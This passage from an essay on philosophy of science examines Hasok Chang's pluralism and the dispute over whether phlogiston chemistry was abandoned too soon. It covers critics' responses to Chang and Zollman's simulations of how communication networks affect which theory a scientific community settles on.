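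A third benefit is that different systems can serve different aims. Bhakthavatsalam's *Revisiting Stance Voluntarism* describes an example from the philosopher Curtis Forbes. In nineteenth-century research on electricity and magnetism, Wilhelm Weber wanted precise measurements of natural constants, James Clerk Maxwell and his followers wanted predictive mathematical principles, and Hermann von Helmholtz wanted to produce new phenomena. Success at one of these aims did not bring success at the others.

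Several systems can also achieve the same aim in different ways. Suppose a physicist wants to predict where an electron is likely to land on a screen. In Erwin Schrödinger's version of quantum mechanics, she calculates how a wave spreads. In Richard Feynman's, she adds up a contribution from every path the electron might take. In David Bohm's, the electron follows one definite path, and a wave guides it. All three give the same predictions, but Chang wants to keep them, along with Werner Heisenberg's and Paul Dirac's versions, because each gives a different insight. The French physicist Pierre Duhem sneered that English physicists could understand nothing without a mechanical model, but Chang thinks that if that is true, they are entitled to their models.

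Some of these versions are arguably one theory in different notation. Schrödinger's and Heisenberg's, for example, are mathematically equivalent. Bohm's is a better example for Chang because it includes a claim about what the electron does on its way to the screen.

### Benefits of interaction

Systems can achieve more when scientists combine them, and Chang's favourite example is the Global Positioning System (GPS). A phone picks up radio signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres above the earth. Each signal carries the time at which it left, and the phone multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. It needs four satellites, because it has to work out its position in three dimensions and also correct its own cheap clock. The work divides up like this:

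| Job | Theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting where the satellites are | Newtonian mechanics | Two orbits a day, at about 3.9 kilometres a second |
| Keeping time | Quantum mechanics | Atomic clocks, which use the fixed frequency of radiation that certain atoms absorb |
| Correcting for the satellites' speed | Special relativity | The clocks lose about 7 microseconds a day |
| Correcting for weaker gravity | General relativity | The clocks gain about 46 microseconds a day |
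| Giving a position | Geometry of a round earth, treated as standing still | Latitude, longitude and height |
| Giving directions | A flat street map | A left turn in 200 metres |

The two relativistic effects leave a net gain of between 38 and 39 microseconds a day. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time, so engineers set the clocks to run slightly slow before launch. (Chang calls the satellites "geostatic", but they do not stay above one spot.)

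Chang points out that no single theory covers everything GPS relies on, and that physicists have not even unified quantum mechanics with general relativity. Engineers take what they need from each theory and still produce a system that works extremely well. But GPS is a weak example of incommensurable systems working together, because its designers can treat Newtonian mechanics as an approximation to Einstein's, and a flat street map as an approximation to part of a round earth. The designers also know which theory to trust where the theories differ.

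Chang (2016), in *Pragmatic Realism*, takes a similar example from the philosopher Roberto Torretti. Mercury's oval orbit slowly turns around the sun. Newton's theory explains about 530 arcseconds of this turning per century by the pull of the other planets. General relativity accounts for another 43, in a calculation that leaves those planets out. Physicists add the two figures, and Torretti thinks they are combining theories that cannot both be right. But physicists can also derive both effects from general relativity by using approximations, so they do not need two theories to explain the orbit, though adding the figures is a convenient shortcut.

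Scientists can also borrow from a system they reject, as Lavoisier did when he used Priestley's and Cavendish's experiments. Weber believed that electricity consisted of particles acting on one another at a distance. In 1856 he and Rudolf Kohlrausch measured the ratio between two units of electric charge, which has the dimensions of a speed. Maxwell, who preferred to explain electrical forces by a medium filling space, put their figure into his theory and found that waves in the medium would travel at about 310,000 kilometres a second. Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light at about 315,000 kilometres a second, and Maxwell concluded that light was a wave in the same medium. Forbes argues that Maxwell's theory would have been less successful without Weber's data.

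Chang thinks philosophers too often treat competition between systems only as a way to rank them, when rivals also force each other to repair weak arguments. Aristotle's followers, for instance, had a good argument against a spinning earth. If the earth spun, the ground at the equator would move east at about 463 metres a second. A ball dropped from the hand takes about half a second to fall, and in that time the ground would move some 230 metres, so the ball should land that far to the west. Instead, it lands at the person's feet.

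Galileo had to create new physics to answer this. He proposed that people do not notice a motion they share, and that a ball already moving with the earth's surface keeps that motion as it falls. The second idea became the principle of inertia, although in Galileo's version the motion followed the curve of the earth instead of a straight line. The Aristotelians improved their opponents' physics before they lost, so the example is good evidence for having a serious rival but weaker evidence for keeping one after it has lost.

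### What is real, and what is true

A realist will want to know which of several incompatible systems describes what is really there. In 2012 Chang answered with what he called active realism. He defined reality as whatever can resist our will. For example, a cook cannot unboil an egg by deciding to. He took realism to be a commitment to learn as much as possible about this reality, and argued that a community with several systems would come into contact with more of it than a community with one.

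By 2016 Chang had decided that the definition did not work, and he wrote that he had been "talking nonsense". If reality is completely independent of human concepts, nobody can say anything about it, not even that scientists are learning about it.

He replaced it with a definition based on the philosopher Ian Hacking's remark about positrons, "If you can spray them, then they're real." Chang counts something as real if people rely on its existence and basic properties in an activity that works. *If you can spray phlogiston, is it real?* (Chang 2017) extends this to whatever the important concepts in a coherent system of practice refer to. The definition is broad enough to include orbitals, which chemists use to explain reactions and picture as places for individual electrons. In quantum mechanics, electrons are identical and none has its own orbital, but Chang regards orbitals as real because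 chemists use them so successfully. He also regards phlogiston as real within the area where it worked.

The definition depends on what Chang now calls operational coherence. An activity is operationally coherent if its parts fit together in a way that makes sense for achieving its aim. To light a match, a person has to hold the box firmly, push the match at the right angle and speed, and stop when it catches. Coherence does not guarantee success, since a gust of wind can still blow the match out, and a careless attempt can succeed by luck. Operational coherence also differs from logical consistency. People can tell a consistent story about almost anything, but agreeing that a wet match is dry will not enable them to light it.

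Chang (2022), in *Truth*, a chapter of the book *Realism for Realistic People*, defines truth in the same way. A statement is true to the extent that people can rely on it in operationally coherent activities. (He is defining statements whose truth does not rest on the truth of others.) Truth is therefore a matter of degree. Nineteenth-century chemists relied on the statement that carbon forms four bonds when they replaced the hydrogen atoms in methane with chlorine:

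CH₄ → CH₃Cl → CH₂Cl₂ → CHCl₃ → CCl₄

The replacement works exactly four times, as the statement predicts. But the statement did not explain carbon monoxide (CO), so Chang calls its truth limited.

A successful activity might also involve beliefs that contribute nothing to it. Chang's test is to deny such a belief and see whether the activity still works. Physicists can solve Maxwell's equations while denying that the ether exists, so belief in the ether is superfluous to that activity. He adds that it was not superfluous for Maxwell, who used a model of the ether to find the equations.

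### Both accounts of water

On this account, two incommensurable systems can both contain truths, provided that each supports activities that work. Chemists of the 1780s relied on statements such as these:

- Inflammable air gives phlogiston to a calx and turns it into a metal.
- Water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen.
- Water is an element.

Priestley relied on the statement about phlogiston when he predicted that calx of lead would turn into lead in inflammable air. Lavoisier relied on the statement that water is a compound to explain the same experiment and to decompose steam. Chang can therefore call both statements true to some extent. It is harder to find an activity that needed water to be an element. Cavendish made water without clearly settling whether it was one. Ritter used the idea to explain why the two gases appear at separate wires, but chemists who thought water was a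 compound collected the same gases. By Chang's test, the belief was mostly superfluous, so his definition does not make every part of an old system true.

Phlogiston may also fail the test, because a chemist who denies that it exists can heat the same calx in the same gas and get the same lead. But a phlogiston chemist can do this too, while denying that the gas removes oxygen. If the activity is just making lead, neither explanation is necessary and only the recipe is true. If it includes Priestley's reasoning before the experiment, phlogiston was necessary, as the ether was for Maxwell. How much truth a theory contains therefore depends on how one describes the activity, and Chang says no description is uniquely right.

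Chang can still rank modern chemistry above phlogiston chemistry, because he thinks truth varies in scope. Chemists now rely on the formula H₂O in far more activities than anyone ever based on phlogiston. But he has to say that the phlogiston theory was less widely true, whereas a convergent realist would say that phlogiston does not exist.

### Usefulness and truth

The pragmatist William James described the true as "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". Many readers took him to mean that people may believe whatever is convenient. Chang thinks "expedient" was a poor word choice and that "operational coherence" expresses James's idea better. Critics can still object that a false statement may be very useful.

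A phone that gives directions on a flat map is a good example. Over one kilometre, the earth's surface curves away from a flat plane by only about eight centimetres. A convergent realist can use this figure to explain why flat maps work in a town but mislead on a flight across the Atlantic. Chang can say that "the ground is flat" is true for walking across town but not for crossing an ocean, but this only restates the fact the realist set out to explain.

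Chang replies that nobody can compare a theory directly with the world, and that people find out whether a statement is true by relying on it and seeing what happens. He is right about how people test statements, but a test is different from what it tests for. A doctor uses a thermometer to find out whether a patient has a fever, but the patient would have the fever even if nobody measured it.

El Mawas (2021), in *Probing ‘operational coherence’ in Hasok Chang’s pragmatic realism*, argues that operational coherence is too weak to replace the idea that true statements correspond to the world. If coherence neither guarantees success nor is necessary for it, it is a poor guide for scientists. El Mawas proposes tying coherence to systematic success and suggests that coherence and correspondence could complement each other. Dewulf (2026), in *Chang’s Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, finds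 the concept ambiguous and looks for ways to define it more precisely through a practice's community and history.

The philosopher Michela Massimi also reconciles plurality with realism, but without changing the meaning of truth as much as Chang does. Her view, perspectival realism, holds that scientists always work from a perspective, meaning the knowledge, instruments and methods available to their community at a given time. Physicists, for example, have modelled the atomic nucleus both as a drop of liquid and as particles arranged in shells. Taken literally, the two models conflict, but Massimi treats many such models as ways of exploring what is possible. Claims made from one perspective can still be true or false of the world, and people with other perspectives can assess them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Margaret Morrison's doubt that anyone can defend conflicting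 models without treating them as mere instruments. In *Realism*, Chang (2022) describes his own view, which he now calls activist realism, as akin to perspectival realism, though he defines realism as a commitment to learn as much as possible. Massimi can account for phlogiston more easily than Chang can, since she can say that chemists learned a great deal using a concept that refers to nothing.

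### Is this relativism?

Chang prefers "many things go" to Feyerabend's best-known slogan, "anything goes". He says that coherence "rules out many things, but also rules in many things". Nobody can make a coherent activity out of walking through walls, no matter how many people agree that it is possible.

But relativists do not have to believe that anything goes. Kusch, in *Epistemic relativism, scepticism, pluralism*, defines relativism only as the denial that anyone can rank sets of standards on neutral grounds. A relativist can still judge claims by the standards she accepts, just as a referee can enforce the rules of football without proving them better than the rules of rugby. Veigl (2020), in *Notes on a complicated relationship*, argues that the common ways of separating pluralism from relativism fail. Veigl also thinks pluralists worry too much about keeping the two separate, because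 accepting relativism would not stop them from judging claims.

By Kusch's definition, Chang is a relativist about some parts of the dispute over water but not others. Experiments that favoured neither side could settle whether pure inflammable air produces fixed air, the point on which Kirwan gave way. But Lavoisier valued a simple, consistent scheme, while Priestley wanted to account for everything he observed, and no experiment could show which mattered more.

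Seal, who has reconstructed Chang's argument in detail, thinks this leaves room for astrology. According to Seal, Chang assumes that his pluralism excludes astrology but does not show that it does. An astrologer draws up a chart, interprets it and gives advice, and these steps fit together well. If she predicts a difficult month and her client has one, she counts the prediction as a success. A scientist will object that the prediction was too vague, and the astrologer may answer that the scientist's idea of prediction is too narrow. Seal doubts that anyone can settle such disputes without being arbitrary, because each side's deeper commitments shape how it interprets values such as predictive power. *Stance Pluralism, Scientology, and the Problem of Relativism* similarly argues that Anjan Chakravartty's pluralism about approaches to what exists cannot exclude practices like those in Scientology.

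Chang can answer the astrologer when she competes with scientists at the same task. If she says that her charts predict illness better than a doctor does, researchers can count the results. If she says only that she comforts people, she may be right, but she is no longer a rival to medicine. This answer covers many real cases, but it fails if she claims to predict illness and rejects every way of counting. In the introduction to *Realism for Realistic People*, Chang still warns scientists against simply shutting down opposition, even when arguing with religious fundamentalists.

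### Holding several stances at once

Bhakthavatsalam extends Chang's pluralism from communities to individuals. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen uses "stance" for a cluster of values, attitudes, commitments and beliefs that guides a person's inquiries. A scientist with a realist stance looks for hidden causes, while one with an empiricist stance distrusts explanations that go beyond what people can observe. Van Fraassen thinks any stance is rational if it does not defeat its own purposes, and that people choose among such stances according to their values. He also thinks that a person who takes one stance rules out holding its competitors.

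Bhakthavatsalam disagrees with this last step. Weber's realism about electrical particles led him to make precise measurements, which Maxwell could use without being a realist about those particles. Outsiders who value the results a stance has produced have a reason to encourage it, even if they do not share its values. They may also have a reason to adopt it when it suits the task. A biologist could expect gradual change in one group of animals and long stability broken by rapid change in another, and might even use both approaches on the same group.

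Switching between systems is easy to accept for working methods but harder to accept for beliefs. A person can use a hammer in the morning and a saw in the afternoon, but she cannot sincerely believe that electrons exist while designing an instrument and then stop believing it while writing up the results. She can act as if they exist, but a convinced realist would say that she has not taken the realist stance.

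### How long, and at what cost

Someone could accept all seven benefits and still doubt that scientists should keep several systems permanently. Keeping alternatives as insurance makes sense only while the favored system might be wrong. If more trials raised the probability that an infection is the cause from 0.77 to 0.999, there would be little reason to keep funding research into diet. Kitcher's 1990 view required plurality only while such uncertainty remained.

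Chang thinks some uncertainty always remains, because scientists have been confident before and turned out to be wrong. But the remaining risk can be too small to matter. For example, universities don't need to maintain HO chemistry in case chemists revise the formula of water. Differences in aims are a stronger reason for lasting plurality, because people will go on wanting different things from science even when they agree about which theory is more accurate. Often, though, this only justifies keeping an old system as a tool, as engineers keep Newtonian mechanics, and monists don't object to that.

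Chang also offers no rule for dividing money and people among systems. A committee with ten posts cannot tell from his argument whether to give a rival theory one post or four, or when to stop supporting it. Bhakthavatsalam's test would help a little, since the committee could ask whether the rival has produced anything that outsiders value, but a new system may not have done so yet.

Chang's best practical answer is that some kinds of plurality require few resources. A historian can repeat an experiment from 1806 with a piece of copper wire, without taking a chemist's post. Physicists who need a new particle accelerator to develop a rival theory have a harder case to make, and would need some evidence that developing neglected systems justifies the expense. Chang's main evidence comes from chemistry, where he thinks scientists might have discovered the electron much earlier if chemists had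 kept phlogiston.

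## Was phlogiston given up too soon? The dispute since 2012

Chang wrote in 2012 that he became a pluralist because "I could not honestly convince myself that the phlogiston theory ..." (quoted by Kusch). He thinks Priestley's phlogiston chemistry and Lavoisier's chemistry were about equally wrong by modern standards and both partly succeeded, so chemists around 1790 had no decisive reason to drop either. He also thinks chemistry might have arrived sooner at the electron and the study of energy if some of them had kept working on phlogiston. Historians and philosophers have challenged each of these claims.

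### Phlogiston, energy and electrons

Chang cites two later chemists in support. One of them, William Odling, connected phlogiston with energy in 1871. A chemist who only weighs what goes into a fire and what comes out will miss the energy the fire releases. Phlogiston chemists thought fuel contained something it gave up as heat and light, which is roughly how people now talk about the energy in coal.

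In 1926 Gilbert Newton Lewis made a similar suggestion about electricity. Chemists now explain the burning of magnesium as a transfer of electrons from the metal to oxygen:

Mg → Mg²⁺ + 2e⁻

O + 2e⁻ → O²⁻

Phlogiston chemists also held that a burning metal gives something up, namely phlogiston, and Priestley thought that the gas now called oxygen could absorb a lot of it. Even their explanation that metals are alike because they all contain phlogiston has a modern counterpart, since metals shine and conduct electricity because some of their electrons move freely.

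More than two dozen eighteenth-century authors wrote about links between phlogiston and electricity. Chang thinks work on such links might also have helped scientists discover cathode rays (streams of electrons in a nearly empty glass tube), radioactivity, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal.

The Dutch experimenter Martinus van Marum came closest to what Chang has in mind. In 1785 he used electric discharges to turn several calces back into metals, and concluded that electric matter either was phlogiston or contained it. But as Blumenthal and Ladyman report, Tiberius Cavallo soon pointed out that the same discharges also turned metals into calces. Van Marum decided that year that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better.

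Other authors agreed even less. One held that a negatively charged body contains phlogiston and a positively charged one contains fire. Priestley speculated about a link between phlogiston and electricity in 1774 but listed them as separate principles in 1794. Kusch also points out that Chang's route to the electron requires phlogiston to be a weightless fluid, whereas Kirwan identified it with inflammable air, which has weight.

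### One system or several?

Chang writes of a contest between "the phlogistonist system" and "the oxygenist system". He defines a system of practice as a coherent set of activities, and Kusch argues that phlogiston chemists never had one. Stahl, his French followers and the British chemists of the 1780s had different aims and methods. The British measured gases, for instance, which had played no part in the older French work. They also attacked one another. When Cavendish objected that nobody had made fixed air from inflammable air, Lavoisier used the objection against Kirwan.

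Chang answers that the contradictions lie between versions of the phlogiston system, and that he is comparing Lavoisier's chemistry with the best of these versions. Kusch replies that Chang never explains how to tell which versions are best. Blumenthal and Ladyman go further, arguing that by the end the theories reliably shared only the word "phlogiston". On their reading, Cavendish, Kirwan and Priestley came to think that phlogiston stays in the calx as part of something else. This contradicts the philosopher Musgrave's suggestion that all phlogiston chemists at least agreed that burning and calcination release phlogiston.

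A pluralist can accept that there were several phlogiston systems, but their variety makes Chang's advice harder to follow, because a chemist in 1790 who wanted to keep phlogiston would first have had to choose between contradictory theories.

### The evidence in 1790–1791

In his 2010 paper, Chang examined the best philosophical explanations of why chemists changed sides and found all of them inadequate. Philip Kitcher had argued that phlogiston chemists gave convoluted explanations of weight. Chang replied that this was true of Kirwan but not of Cavendish. Andrew Pyle had argued that Lavoisier could explain burning with three ingredients (fuel, oxygen and caloric) where his later opponents needed four. Chang answered that Lavoisier also counted light as a substance, and that a difference of one substance is a poor reason for choosing a theory of chemistry.

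Chang thought Musgrave's explanation was the best. Musgrave held that scientists should follow the theory that keeps making successful new predictions, and that after 1783 only Lavoisier's did. But Chang asked which predictions these were. Lavoisier decided that water was a compound only after Cavendish had made some. He also expected iron filings to rust in water and give off hydrogen, and they did, but Cavendish could explain this by saying that the iron gave its phlogiston to the water. Lavoisier was also confident that chemists would one day extract oxygen from marine acid, which contains none.

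Chang concluded that nobody could give a clear verdict without some agreed way of adding up successes and failures across many phenomena. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018), in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, offer no such formula, but they do compare the theories topic by topic, using what chemists could have known in 1790–1791:

| Topic | Phlogiston theories | Lavoisier's chemistry | Better supported |
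|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | Water without phlogiston (Cavendish); several changing views (Priestley) | A simple substance | Lavoisier's, though some things also burn in chlorine |
| Hydrogen | Phlogiston (Kirwan); water with phlogiston (Cavendish); heat with phlogiston (Scheele, in one version) | A simple substance | Lavoisier's |
| Calcination | Air enters the metal and forms water (Cavendish) or fixed air (Kirwan) | The metal absorbs oxygen, which accounts for its extra weight | Lavoisier's |
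| Water | Already present in the two gases (Cavendish, Priestley) | A compound that weighs about as much as the two gases | Lavoisier's |
| Acids | Many incompatible theories, mostly untestable | Most known acids contain oxygen; prussic acid almost certainly does not | Lavoisier's, but the question was still open |
| Heat | Many incompatible theories | Heat makes things melt and boil; caloric is doubtful | Lavoisier's on melting and boiling; nobody's on what heat is |

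They find that the comparison was "overwhelmingly in favour of the new chemistry", though it would have been less clear before 1785 and became steadily clearer from 1787. They answer Chang's question about predictions by arguing that Lavoisier's scheme led chemists to expect far more new compounds than any earlier theory had. A chemist who discovered a metal, for example, could expect it to form an oxide, and the oxide to form salts with the known acids.

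Chang had already objected to setting a single theory against many rivals. He pointed out that Christians disagree among themselves, but this gives none of them a reason to become a Scientologist. The objection works against a simple count of phlogiston theories, but less well against Blumenthal and Ladyman, who had examined each theory separately in their earlier paper. Cavendish had no direct evidence that the gases contained water before they exploded. Priestley assumed in some arguments that phlogiston could pass through glass and in others that it could not, which let him explain almost any result.

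Priestley, like Lavoisier, valued consistency. He wrote that nobody should adopt a "loose and incoherent" system without the most urgent necessity, and he cited Newton's rule against inventing unnecessary causes. His own theories met these standards poorly. His appeal to them weakens the objection that weight and consistency were Lavoisier's standards and that Priestley cared more about accounting for every observation. It also weakens Chang's claim that the two sides' standards were incommensurable, although they may still have ranked the same standards differently.

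### Converts and campaigners

Chang doubts that chemists changed their minds as quickly as historians have assumed, though one would expect most of them to have been persuaded if the evidence was so one-sided. He told Chemistry World that "the chemical revolution as we know it never really happened". He found a letter of 1800 in which Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, congratulates the astronomer William Herschel on discovering the sun's invisible heat rays. Banks advised him to call them "radiant heat" and avoid the word "caloric", because the French system "already totters on its base". Herschel agreed. But doubting caloric did not mean supporting phlogiston, and Chang accepts that most of Lavoisier's newer critics did not want it back.

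Kusch's figures for France, taken from the historian Carleton Perrin, suggest a rapid change. By 1789, 45 authors had accepted the central points of Lavoisier's system. Another 24 publicly supported them during the 1790s, and 6, or 8 per cent of the total, continued to resist. In the German-speaking lands, Sweden and Spain the argument came five to ten years later, so a German who was undecided in 1790 may have been at an earlier stage. Kusch also objects to Chang's list of chemists who stayed neutral. It includes Berthollet, one of Lavoisier's closest allies, because he disagreed with Lavoisier about acids.

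Chang gives many reasons for keeping phlogiston, but Kusch complains that he does not discuss why any particular chemist gave it up. Berthollet gave his reasons in a letter of May 1785. He had defended phlogiston for as long as Lavoisier could not explain where inflammable air came from and was mistaken about nitrous acid. He changed sides once Lavoisier had solved both problems, as one would expect of someone who was weighing the evidence.

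Chang partly attributes the change to Lavoisier's "ruthless campaign". His book describes the phlogiston chemists as "mature" amateurs with inexpensive equipment, and Lavoisier as "dogmatic" and in need of government money. Kusch thinks Chang has adopted the losing side's propaganda. Lavoisier paid for most of his instruments himself, and Cavendish and Kirwan were also very rich. Priestley had a wealthy patron, sold instruments and was ready to attack competitors. Lavoisier's allies contradicted him in public, even in joint publications. According to the historian Frederic Holmes, Priestley started the myth that Lavoisier was a clumsy experimenter who lived off other people's results.

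The campaign was real, however. Lavoisier's group had great influence in the French Academy and founded its own journal. One historian writes that chemists in Germany "virtually ostracized" two colleagues who held on to phlogiston. But Chang himself says the campaign cannot explain everything, since phlogiston did not return after Lavoisier's execution in 1794.

### Reasons to trust a measurement

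Kusch's main argument starts from the fact that few chemists could repeat all the important experiments, so most had to decide whose reports to believe. He grants for the sake of argument that experiments and theory alone did not settle the matter. Even so, he argues, by the 1780s or 1790s most people following the dispute had overwhelmingly good reasons to side with Lavoisier, because he and his allies had a better record, higher standing and a more convincing plan for chemistry as a whole.

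Trust matters most when scientists disagree about both what an experiment shows and whether anyone has done it properly. They can't tell who did it properly without knowing the right result, which they need a properly done experiment to find out. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

Kusch's example, taken from the historian Karl Hufbauer, concerns the red calx of mercury, which Lavoisier had heated to obtain oxygen. In 1790 and 1791 several German phlogiston chemists reported that freshly made calx gave off no oxygen, and suggested that Lavoisier had used old calx that had absorbed water from the air. Lavoisier's supporters in Berlin repeated the experiment and found oxygen every time. By 1792 the phlogiston chemists accepted that oxygen appeared but said that it came from the absorbed water. They proposed a test that involved driving out all the water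 and then heating the dry calx until it turned into mercury. If oxygen still appeared, the phlogiston chemists could say that some water had remained.

Sigismund Hermbstädt, a Berlin chemist, ended the deadlock in 1793. He used some calx that his opponents had sent him and offered them some of his own to check. More than a dozen witnesses watched him work, including physicians, senior officials and his opponents' students. Each time, the oxygen weighed as much as the calx had lost. He published the results in a widely read newspaper, and within months the leading phlogiston chemists conceded.

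Kusch emphasises the witnesses, the publicity and the fact that German Protestant chemists already regarded one another as competent judges. These all helped, but using the other side's calx was also good experimental practice, because it removed the suspicion that Hermbstädt had chosen a sample to suit himself. Trust can therefore follow from evidence as well as make up for a lack of it. This brings Kusch closer to Blumenthal and Ladyman than his argument suggests. They describe what a chemist with enough time and information could have concluded, and he explains how people with less of both could reasonably reach the same conclusion.

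Neither argument shows that every chemist should have stopped working on phlogiston. A person can believe a theory is probably wrong and still think someone should pursue it, as Kitcher did when he recommended dividing scientists among rival lines of research. Blumenthal and Ladyman stress that chemists were free to choose, held many different positions, and never all agreed. In their view, the change was both rational and widespread. Keeping more chemists on phlogiston would have meant persuading or paying some of them to develop a theory they no longer believed.

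### Two systems or one practice?

Chang thinks phlogiston never came back because chemists were slowly giving up the idea of "principles", special substances that give their properties to others, as phlogiston was supposed to make things combustible. They came to think of all substances as building blocks with weights that add up. Lavoisier's chemistry fitted this trend better, although his caloric and acid-making oxygen were also rather like principles.

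Klein (2014), in *A Revolution that never happened*, argues that chemists treated phlogiston as one of the components of other substances. In 1718 the French chemist Étienne François Geoffroy published a table showing which substances combine most readily with which, and it listed phlogiston alongside metals, acids and other ordinary laboratory materials. The Swedish chemist Torbern Bergman later tried to measure how much phlogiston each metal contained. Klein concludes that Lavoisier and his opponents agreed on what kinds of substances exist, how to explain reactions and how to measure them. Lavoisier also left large parts of chemistry unchanged, including most of the study of minerals and of plant and animal materials.

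Klein denies that the Chemical Revolution was a revolution, because she thinks a scientific revolution has to change scientists' basic beliefs about what exists, their kinds of explanation and their typical methods. *What was revolutionary about the Chemical Revolution?* takes the opposite view, that Lavoisier's reforms of language, apparatus and method made the episode more revolutionary than Kuhn had thought. Whether to call it a revolution matters less here than Klein's evidence of common ground. If the two sides had so much in common, chemists could change sides fairly easily, and many had a practical reason to adopt Lavoisier's system, because its new names made teaching and communication simpler. The common ground would also mean that a community that kept both systems would have gained less variety than Chang supposes.

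Chang replied to Kusch and Klein in *The Chemical Revolution revisited* (2015), published in the same journal volume as their papers. He accepted Klein's point that Lavoisier had not drastically changed chemists' ideas of what substances exist, but maintained that the two sides had different problems and standards. He also agreed with Kusch that social causes helped shape the outcome. He still thought that Lavoisier's victory was slow and incomplete, and he denied that chemists had overwhelmingly good reasons to trust Lavoisier's side. He thus conceded that the two systems were closer than he had claimed, but kept his view that chemists should have maintained both.

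In *The Chemical Revolution and Perspectivism*, Jacoby proposes a position between Chang's and Klein's. He or she argues that chemists on both sides took part in one practice, with many of the same concepts and problems, but saw it from different perspectives, because their training and circumstances led them to weigh evidence differently. On this view, they could disagree deeply and still answer one another's arguments. Jacoby (2021) makes a similar case in *Acids and Rust*, based on experiments on acids.

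Jacoby thinks the balance gave both sides a good reason to prefer oxygen, since chemists had long trusted the balance and Lavoisier used it best. But Kirwan could accept Lavoisier's weights from the red-hot gun barrel experiment and still deny that the iron had decomposed the water. Weighing gave stronger evidence against phlogiston when chemists considered many reactions together. Kirwan gave up his theory because he had no clear experiment to support a claim that Lavoisier had challenged. Jacoby's account therefore fits the evidence better than the view that the two systems were incommensurable.

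### What a lost alternative would have to show

According to Kusch, Chang's alternative history requires at least that the version of phlogiston leading to the electron had a realistic chance of attracting notice and further work at the time. Chang would also have to identify the next experiments and show that chemists had the instruments for them. J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897 by bending cathode rays with electric and magnetic fields, which required a source of high voltage and a good vacuum pump, which chemists in 1800 did not have.

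Two historical cases come close to testing whether keeping phlogiston would have led chemists toward the electron. Ritter's theory of electrolysis resembled Cavendish's phlogiston theory of water, and Humphry Davy considered several ways of reviving phlogiston after 1800. Until at least 1810, some people hoped and others feared that he would bring it back. Both men had batteries, yet neither came near the electron, and Davy soon dropped the idea. Chang could fairly reply that two men working for a few years are too small a trial. But to argue that a longer trial would have succeeded, he needs evidence that the lack of phlogiston held chemists back, and he would also have to account for the time they might have wasted on it.

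Pluralism does not depend on this case. The general argument for it rests on uncertainty and differing aims, and Kusch says he is criticising Chang's way of defending it, not pluralism itself. The years before 1785 also provide better evidence for pluralism than the years after 1790, because Lavoisier benefited from his rivals' work while the question was still open. He used Priestley's experiments to work out the composition of nitrous acid and Cavendish's to work out that of water. When his group's own water came out slightly acid, Cavendish's paper explained why.

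Blumenthal and Ladyman also describe an earlier loss that supports Chang better than his own example does. In 1630 the French physician Jean Rey argued that metals gain weight in calcination because air mixes with the calx. Stahl insisted that air takes no part in chemical combination. By the time his theory dominated chemistry, few people knew Rey's book. Chemists also neglected Stephen Hales's 1727 experiments on air in solid bodies, although a French translation had appeared in 1735. Limited circulation and poor textbooks partly explain this neglect. But Rey's idea was in print and largely right, and Lavoisier had to work it out again in the 1770s.

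## Simulated communities with rival theories, 2007–2026

Since 2007, some philosophers have written computer programs in which simulated scientists, called agents, choose between rival theories. They can run the same community thousands of times and change one thing, such as who talks to whom. The programmer decides beforehand which theory is better, and can check whether the agents find it. History can't be rerun in this way, for example to see whether chemists would have found the electron if half of those in Europe had kept working on phlogiston after 1790. Experiments on living people are also limited. Zollman (2025) points out in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that it would be difficult to rearrange the contacts of ten thousand people, and that volunteers can't stop being biased on request.

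### Two treatments and four researchers

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, borrowed a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Medical researchers know how well an old treatment works, but not whether a new one is better or worse. In each round:

1. Each agent tries the treatment she thinks is probably better.
2. She observes how well it works.
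3. She exchanges results with her neighbours in the network.
4. She uses Bayes's rule to update her belief about the new treatment.

Using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, so if every agent goes back to the old treatment, the community cannot correct a mistake.

Zollman gives an example with four researchers, A, B, C and D. The new treatment is in fact better, but only C and D think so, and only they try it. A bad result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Both get a bad result, which happens with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and all four researchers hear about both. D began with a belief of 0.66 that the new treatment was better, and her belief is now

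(0.66 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.66 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.34 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.46

The same calculation gives the others' beliefs:

| Researcher | Belief in the new treatment at the start | After everyone hears both results | If C and D do not hear from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When everyone hears everything, all four beliefs fall below 0.5 and the community permanently abandons the better treatment. If C and D do not hear from each other, D tries that treatment again. One good result would raise her belief back to 0.66, and three in a row would persuade B, who hears about them.

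Zollman then simulated communities of up to about ten agents, running each one 10,000 times. He compared a ring, in which each agent hears only from the two beside her, with a wheel, which adds a central agent linked to everyone, and a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. Agents in the ring found the better treatment most often and those in the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster when its agents succeeded. He also tried every possible network of three to six agents, and those with fewer links were generally more reliable but slower, because a run of misleading results reached only a few agents at a time.

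### Disagreement that ends

The sparser networks preserved what Zollman, in a 2010 paper, called transient diversity, in which opinions differ long enough for a community to test its options before it reaches agreement. His historical example was research on stomach ulcers, which Wu and O'Connor (2021) retell in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* Early in the twentieth century, scientists disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused most ulcers. An influential but flawed 1954 study convinced them that bacteria could not live in the stomach. They agreed that acid was the cause until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that it was bacteria. If fewer scientists had known about the 1954 study, some might have kept looking for bacteria.

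Zollman's model fits the history of ulcer research better than the dispute over the composition of water. Its agents cannot learn about the new treatment by using the old one. Chemists who gave up phlogiston, however, still produced evidence about it, and Lavoisier learned a great deal from experiments that Priestley and Cavendish had designed with phlogiston in mind.

These simulations also support only a temporary plurality of theories. One treatment is better by design, and a community succeeds when everyone agrees that it is better. If the agents never agreed, some patients would go on getting the worse treatment. The simulations therefore support Chang's argument that rival theories are a hedge against error, and Kitcher's early view that a community should divide its labour until one theory wins. They have no bearing on Chang's argument that people want different things from science,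 because the agents all want the same thing.

### How far the result holds

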